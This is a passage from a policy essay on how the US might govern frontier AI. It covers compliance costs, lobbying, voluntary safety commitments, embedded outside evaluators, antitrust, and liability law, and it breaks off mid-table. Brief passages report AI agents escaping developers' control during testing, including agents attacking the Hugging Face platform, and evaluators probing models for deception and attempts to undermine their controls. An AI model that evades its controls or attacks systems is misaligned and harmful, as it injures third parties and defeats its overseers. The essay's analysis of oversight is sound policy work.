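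The $500 million revenue threshold does create a problem for companies close to it. A company with a 10 percent profit margin that crosses the threshold and takes on the $5 million compliance cost has to reach $550 million in revenue before its profit recovers. It might limit its growth to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. But a fast-growing AI company probably wouldn't turn away customers to avoid a cost of 1 percent of revenue.

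The cost of computation is already a much larger barrier for frontier developers than compliance. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered new models only if their training computation cost at least $100 million. Spending $5 million on compliance would add at most 5 percent to that, and a newcomer that can raise enough money for the chips can usually pay for lawyers too. A reporting law would therefore exclude few newcomers from frontier development.

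This reasoning fits DeepSeek poorly. If its R1 model really cost about $6 million to train, the same compliance bill would nearly double the cost. A law that covered capable models regardless of their developers' revenue could keep out such competitors. It could also hurt the many small companies that build products on other companies' models, if it extended its duties to them.

A requirement to get approval before release is a more serious obstacle because it delays sales. Suppose a review takes six months and a newcomer with no other product spends $10 million a month. The newcomer spends $60 million while it waits, whereas an established company can keep selling its previous model. The concern that regulation would entrench large companies is therefore a much stronger objection to licensing than to incident reporting, even if both laws exempt small companies.

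### Who has spent money on AI law

If the largest companies expected regulation to protect them, some of them should be paying lobbyists to push for it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

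These totals cover all of a company's lobbying and do not show which side it took. The table lists spending figures from Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, beside the companies' reported positions. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group hostile to the industry, names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies pushing for blanket preemption of state AI laws, though the companies might describe their aims differently. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among Anthropic's main subjects.

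| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Reported aim |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | Preemption |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | Preemption |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | Preemption |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Federal safety standards, with preemption in its draft bill |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Preemption |

Election spending shows positions more clearly. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg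 Brockman, is also one of its biggest donors.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit group, on condition that the money went to public education rather than elections.

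The networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both accept some safeguards, and they disagree mainly about preemption. Brad Carson, who runs Public First's nonprofit, opposed the preemption in the June draft but told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary. Yet Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties that brought it closer to California's law. According to CNBC, Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

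### Barriers, certainty or lighter duties

At least three motives could explain this spending, and each predicts different behavior. Companies that wanted barriers to entry would support strict duties for everyone and resist exemptions for small rivals. Companies that wanted certainty, which Rinehart considers the more likely motive, would support one clear federal rule even if it imposed some burdens on them. Companies that wanted fewer duties would support preemption while conceding as little as possible in return.

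The barrier explanation fits the evidence worst. Most of the companies in the table reportedly want to displace state rules, and OpenAI's president is funding the campaign for light regulation, although the company publicly supported licensing in 2023. The barrier explanation does predict that Andreessen and Horowitz would oppose strict rules, because they invest in start-ups, but investors usually oppose costly rules for their industry anyway.

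It is harder to tell whether the industry wanted certainty or lighter duties. Leading the Future's change of position on the RAISE Act fits both explanations, because the final act was both lighter and more like California's. The June 2026 House draft is a better test, since it offered three years of preemption in exchange for federal duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, labor and civil society groups opposed it. This suggests at least part of the industry cared more about avoiding duties than about having a single set of rules, though companies may have had different objections.

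Anthropic best fits the theory that large AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors, because it is a leading developer that spends money promoting stronger regulation. However, its leaked draft bill would have let outside evaluators certify themselves, which would do little to keep competitors out. Concern about safety and a wish for predictable federal rules would also explain its actions, and spending records don't show which of these motives it has.

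The industry is at least divided over regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic and OpenAI were backing opposing bills. Public First's spending also contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

AI super PACs have achieved little with their spending so far. They copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, after which Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. The approach worked less well in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general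 election races by late October. These defeats do not rule out capture, because a donor can still gain influence with a member who holds a safe seat. But Congress has enacted neither the preemption that most of the large companies reportedly want nor a licensing system that might protect them.

### How delay can favor insiders

Delay can also entrench large companies. Officials make decisions that affect frontier developers even without a statute, and companies with good access can influence those decisions. Axios reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists.

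This access also has a fixed cost. OpenAI spends $1.2 million a quarter on federal lobbying, or nearly $5 million a year, which is about as much as the compliance bill in the earlier example. A company with $50 million in revenue would have to spend almost a tenth of its revenue to match that.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and argues that the industry's donations to President Trump's inauguration clearly gained it influence over policy. The center campaigns for tighter rules on political money, and the donations are easier to document than their effect. But if personal access does matter, a company unknown to officials is at a disadvantage.

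Private standards can also protect the largest AI companies. Large developers can spare staff to write them, and customers may come to expect whatever those developers already do. When officials decide case by case which models a company may release, a newcomer has no published test to prepare for and no history with those officials. A statute could give every applicant the same criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

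A statute would not end lobbying. Spending on it rose in 2026 as regulation became more likely, and after a law passed, companies would lobby the agency that enforced it. A newcomer that can release its model without approval may also be better off with no statute. The case that delay favors insiders therefore depends on how much power officials already use informally. It is strongest for the most capable models, whose release may already depend on an official's approval, and weak for a small company whose products no official is examining.

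## Soft law: commitments, codes and standards in place of statutes

While Congress waits, AI companies make safety promises and write their own rules. Soft law means commitments, codes and standards that set expectations but that no court enforces directly. If companies follow it, delay harms the public less than one might expect without a federal statute. Speaker Mike Johnson's case for letting AI companies police themselves depends on their following it.

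### Kinds of soft law

The term covers documents that differ a good deal in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Kind | Who writes it | Example | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often with a government | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Bad publicity |
| Company safety framework | One company | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Bad publicity, unless a law requires the company to follow it |
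| Technical standard | A standards body | European standards for high-risk AI | Customers or insurers may refuse to deal with the company |
| Code backed by a statute | Officials, with outside experts | The EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The company must show in another way that it obeys the statute |

The accord in the first row dates from September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House, and President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make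 it binding.

A law can also make a company's own safety framework binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so much of its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary.

### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who argued in 2011 that lawmaking was slowing down, made the case for soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021). Soft law is quick to write and easy to change, so people can try a rule and abandon it if it fails. It can also apply across borders, which statutes usually don't. Marchant recalled that some participants in discussions about nanotechnology 15 years earlier had insisted that only statutes would be adequate, but the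 United States still had no statute specifically on the subject when he wrote.

There are three main objections to soft law. It covers only those who sign up, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord, nor did Microsoft or Amazon. Companies that do sign may not comply, and they can withdraw their promises as easily as they made them.

Marchant's own research supports the objection about compliance. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, he collected 634 soft law programs on AI from around the world and compared them against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The more effective programs were seen as legitimate and had some indirect means of enforcement. Leading scientific journals, for example, will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show they followed agreed standards.

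Marchant also acknowledged that guidelines work best when every company gains by following them. Companies may gain from a standard that makes their products work together, but a rule against manipulating users could cost them money. Most of the promises that matter for frontier AI are costly in the same way.

### Recombinant DNA

The most encouraging precedent for soft law comes from recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments because bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments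 should wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. They also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Universities that broke the guidelines could lose their research money. Companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow them.

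In 1977 members of Congress proposed several bills that would have extended the NIH guidelines to private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the bacterial strain most laboratories used was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Kennedy dropped his bill, and Congress passed none of the others. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978.

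The regulation of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is one of the best historical examples of legislative slowness as a safeguard. A strict statute passed in 1977 would probably have kept in force precautions that scientists soon considered excessive, whereas the NIH could relax its guidelines without a vote in Congress. But the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. The case shows that soft law can avoid overregulation, but it is much weaker evidence that soft law can contain a serious danger.

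Several conditions helped the guidelines work, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A funder can punish violations | The NIH paid for much of the research | Investors and customers pay |
| Experts agree on precautions | Microbiologists already knew how to contain germs | Developers have no agreed test of what is safe |
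| Pausing is cheap | Most researchers were academics, and the industry barely existed | A company could lose sales and its lead |
| There are few participants | Many laboratories, but visible through grants and journals | A handful of companies |
| Legislation is a real threat | Federal bills, and local restrictions in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Federal bills, but a president who opposes most regulation |
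| New evidence is reassuring | The danger looked smaller within a few years | AI agents' break-ins in July 2026 increased concern |

Frontier AI should be easier to monitor than genetics was because few companies develop it, but the difference in funding matters more. The agency that issued the "voluntary" genetics guidelines also paid the researchers, which made compliance close to a condition of employment, and no comparable body has that leverage over OpenAI or Google.

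### How well companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they began making to the Biden administration in 2023. They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

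The study counted only what companies disclosed, and they have good reason to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, took a broader approach in its 2025 AI Safety Index. A panel of experts graded seven companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic got the best grade in the July edition, a C+. The index measures how good the panel thinks a company's safety practices are, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a poor grade. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that government institutes and three private evaluators had tested its o3 model before release. The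 testers could confirm that fairly easily, but many answers about internal practice are harder to check.

An evaluator with access to private data can do better. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, checked one part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report against internal company information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is not a finding that Anthropic broke its policy, but it shows that a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a commitment has been triggered, and under a voluntary framework the company decides.

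### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its promises were conditional. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

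The voluntary approach partly worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it turned on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks in requiring developers to publish safety plans, the sort of influence Marchant expected soft law to have.

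On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. One reason it gave was that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and better models had appeared by the time they finished. Another reason was that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report describing protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

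The most important reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

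The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, outside review of some reports, and a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". It also makes some promises that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

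Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. The last view is too strong, because Anthropic did put the filters in place and pay for them. But Anthropic describes their cost as reasonable, and says the situation where one company pauses while less careful ones race ahead "has not yet arisen". It therefore kept its promise while the cost was reasonable, and dropped the expensive part before that part had been tested.

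If Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, a regulator applying a similar statutory threshold would have had the same trouble. Soft law makes such rules quicker to correct, which Marchant claims as one of its advantages. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by May 26, making four in about three months. But a company can use the same freedom to fix a badly designed test or to escape a burdensome duty, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing.

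Anthropic still saw a need for outside oversight. It complained that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly", and wrote in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every relevant developer. Its original plan relied on governments joining in by the time the hardest safeguards were due. Congress did not, so in this case legislative delay weakened the soft law meant to make up for it.

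### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove confidential information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

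METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the important omitted evidence in general terms. In an earlier pilot covering four companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions had removed almost nothing important to the conclusions.

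A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason is serious, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research might increase the danger that METR was there to measure. But a legislature, unlike a voluntary evaluator, can compel a company to produce evidence and examine it in private.

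A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's better point is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can end its access at any time. The criticism that METR could never embarrass Anthropic looks weaker after November, when METR publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold and disclosed the extent of the redactions.

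OpenAI's program is more limited. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The projects are short and have set subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use.

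OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the program, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. By early December Apollo was complaining too, with its head of research, Alex Meinke, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Apollo had insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so the public could hear about the dispute, but no outside body can settle it by ordering OpenAI to open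 more of its records.

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more permanent system, in which government and industry would set standards together and a market of private auditors would check compliance. This would make audits easier to compare, but it would need to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. One safeguard, suggested by Anthropic's own criteria, is that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

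### The antitrust suit

Companies that will not slow down alone might agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to coordinate a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

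*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies using an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The suit may well fail, because executives who publicly praise a rival's essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But if they did agree, safety would be an uncertain defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it believed low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

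Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Altman is right about publishing safety plans and admitting evaluators, which each company can do alone. But given Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause, a limit on the speed of development would have to be agreed among companies. A plaintiff might see even one company's promise to match its rivals' restraint as part of an agreement. A statute could set the same limit for everyone without that risk.

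### Whether soft law needs a threat behind it

Marchant argued that private standards for self-driving cars might work because companies want to avoid formal regulation, which could cost them more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a safety commitment costs a company $20 million a year and a statute would cost it $100 million a year. If avoiding the statute is its only motive, the company should keep the commitment only if doing so makes the statute at least 20 percentage points less likely.

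Suppose there are six such companies, and that the chance of a statute falls by 30 percentage points if all of them comply. Together they would spend $120 million to avoid an expected cost of $180 million. But if each company's compliance accounts for only five of those points, each spends $20 million to save itself an expected $5 million. Each would rather let the others comply, and the arrangement may collapse.

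The threat of legislation also has to be believable. In February 2026 Anthropic included an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for restructuring its policy. That autumn, with public concern rising and several bills under discussion, the largest companies signed the accord and the two leading developers gave evaluators access. The sequence fits the idea that companies promise more when they expect legislation. It is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and both developers had recent security failures to answer for.

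Other pressures can replace the threat of a statute. The NIH kept its power over laboratories after the 1977 bills failed, because it still controlled their grants. Marchant mentions insurers that refuse to cover a company, and courts that hold it liable for ignoring established industry practice. Frontier developers face some pressure of this kind, but nothing as direct as the loss of a grant.

A voluntary agreement can also weaken the threat of legislation that produced it. When the companies signed the accord, Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled. If Congress treats the signatures as a reason not to legislate, the companies lose one of their main reasons to honor them. Legislators who rely on soft law therefore have to remain willing to replace it with a statute,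 and the companies have to know what failure would lead Congress to do so. The accord specifies no such failure, and Trump and Johnson have given the companies little reason to expect that a failure would lead to a statute.

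## Liability: leaving the courts to decide after harm occurs

AI developers are already subject to liability, the duty to pay for harm they have caused. A company cannot opt out of it the way it can abandon a voluntary promise. After harm occurs, courts decide who must pay. If the prospect of paying makes companies careful enough, Congress can take its time writing a statute.

Most American accident law is common law, which judges develop by deciding disputes and following earlier decisions. The two parts that matter most for AI are negligence and product liability. Under negligence, people must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay when a defective product injures someone. If the defect is a flaw in a single item, such as a cracked brake disc, liability is strict, meaning the manufacturer must pay however careful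 it was. If the design itself is dangerous, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to proving negligence.

### Dickinson's case for general law

Dickinson argues that this old, general law already covers new technology. The argument has three main premises:

1. General law depends on what people did and what harm followed, and rarely on the tool they used.
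2. Courts can fit it to new facts one case at a time, so nobody has to forecast the technology.
3. Legislators know too little to write better rules, and the rules they do write tend to favor insiders and become outdated.

Dickinson concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

Defamation is the best example for this argument. ChatGPT once falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. A defamation case does not require that a person wrote the words. A Georgia court found that a phone book's misprint of a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" could be libel. By the same reasoning, an AI company is liable if careless design leads to a damaging falsehood, or if it learns of the falsehood and leaves it in place.

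Dickinson also uses the history of elevators. By 1905 courts had established that builders must use sound materials and take due care, and that following the industry's usual practice was not a complete defense. Legislatures added rules that now look silly, such as a Minnesota law that required licensed elevator operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But other statutes of the time required safety clutches and automatic doors, and the silly rules are not evidence against those.

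Under the principle about industry practice, a frontier developer could not escape a negligence claim just by showing that its rivals' safeguards were equally weak.

Frontier AI fits product liability less well. Product liability usually requires that a product was defective when the company sold or distributed it, but developers now use powerful models internally before releasing them. Negligence claims don't require a sale or distribution, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such claims, and a cyberattack may cause mostly financial losses. Dickinson's examples mostly involve physical injuries, damaged reputations and deceived customers, where the law is well developed.

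### When courts do better than regulators

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a way to test Dickinson's conclusion. It compares liability with rules that companies must follow before anyone is hurt. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

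Developers know their models better than officials do, which favors liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own precautions, so no agency has to specify them. But this advantage is smaller if developers don't know what their models are doing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not learn that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later.

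Liability is also slightly cheaper to run than regulation. Courts cost little until somebody sues, while a regulator has to inspect even companies that would never have hurt anyone. The advantage is small because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the harm they could cause.

One argument against relying on liability is that people cannot sue over incidents they never hear about. OpenAI acknowledged to California investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody, but outsiders cannot check.

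Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI creates both kinds of risk. Defamation of a mayor by a chatbot resembles an ordinary accident, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a serious hazard to health.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company's AI has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is 1 percent of that, or $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. If a safeguard costing $300 million a year would remove the danger entirely, the company would lose money by buying it, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm.

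If *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the harm it would cause and *A* the most the company can pay, the company's expected yearly cost is *pA* instead of *pL* whenever *A* is smaller than *L*. The company then has a financial reason to prevent only part of the harm, and that share shrinks as the possible disaster gets larger.

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause may take too little care and start projects it should have avoided. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

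The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $60 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected liability from $100 million to $50 million a year, so the company saves less than it spends. Under negligence, if courts consider the safeguard reasonable care, buying it removes the company's liability and saves $100 million, so the company buys it. But this works only if the company knows what courts will consider reasonable, and developers have no agreed test of what is safe. A safeguard that costs more than $100 million a year is a bad investment for the company under either rule.

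Some developers can pay more than $10 billion. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A company that could pay at most that much would bear only 18 percent of a $100 billion loss.

Insurance could close the gap, but a company in this position has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full coverage would be $1 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would cover harm the company could never have paid for. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, so that the company would have to count the full expected harm as a business cost.

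Compulsory insurance may make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see the company's precautions, because the company no longer stands to lose even its own assets. If insurers can see those precautions, they can charge careful companies less. In Shavell's example, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. AI safety depends heavily on internal practices that are also hard to see. An insurer might need access like that of the METR team inside Anthropic, and would also need enough money to pay a $100 billion claim.

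The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments require operators of large nuclear reactors to carry private insurance and to share any accident costs above that coverage. The law also caps what the industry has to pay. A similar law for frontier AI would increase the money available to victims, but a cap would leave the public to bear part of the largest losses.

Another option is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. As Shavell notes, this would exclude companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case, so it would help the largest developers. Courts could also make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause, and the threat of prison may influence executives who have little to fear from their company's bankruptcy.

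Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment, correct for injured people who don't sue. If only one in four sues, multiplying each award by four makes the company's total payment roughly equal to the harm it caused. But if a company cannot pay $100 billion, raising the amount it owes to $400 billion will not make it pay more.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the company can still pay. In the example above, the company escapes $900 million of expected cost a year. If it had one near miss a year that did $5 million in harm, a court would have to add $900 million in punitive damages each time, or 180 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's proposal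 could make companies more careful, but courts probably could not award the full amount it calls for.

### Proving what caused the harm

People who sue must usually show that the defendant's conduct caused their injury. Dickinson accepts that this can be difficult with AI. For example, a self-driving truck might accelerate into stopped traffic because its neural network misclassified the cars as scenery, and nobody may be able to trace the error to a particular decision by a programmer.

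Dickinson suggests several ways for courts to respond. They could change nothing and leave the loss with victims, who can buy their own insurance. They could apply strict liability to AI that causes physical injuries. They could also use the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which courts presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. The classic case, from 1863, involved a barrel that fell on a man walking past a flour dealer's window. In 2013 a federal judge let litigation over suddenly accelerating Toyotas continue, even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug.

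Another proposal, from Mihailis Diamantis, compares an AI's record with the records of others doing the same task. The AI would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for people and AI systems together. That could work well for driving, where accidents are common enough to count. It would be of little use for rare catastrophes, because no person or AI system would have one on record until the first happened.

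Dickinson does not choose among these options, because several could work. That flexibility helps judges but leaves developers unsure what standard they will face. It also weakens the claim that general law already provides the answer, since someone still has to decide who bears the loss. A legislature could do so before anyone is hurt.

AI agents make blame harder to assign. One company may develop a model, another may modify it, and a third may run it as an agent for a customer who gave vague instructions, so each can blame the others. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, but an AI agent is not legally an employee, and courts would have to decide whether to extend the rule to agents. The SAFE AI Act draft would resolve some of this uncertainty by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a criminal deliberately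 uses a model to do harm, a court may hold only the criminal responsible.

The EU tried to make such cases easier to prove. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken certain duties, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

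A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, is still in place. It treats software as a product, contains similar rules on evidence, and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. Even in Europe, then, liability for harm from AI agents still depends largely on each country's general rules.

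### The lawsuits of 2026

Several plaintiffs are testing whether general law can control frontier developers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. Three larger efforts followed in the autumn.

| Plaintiffs and filing date | Defendants | Main claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
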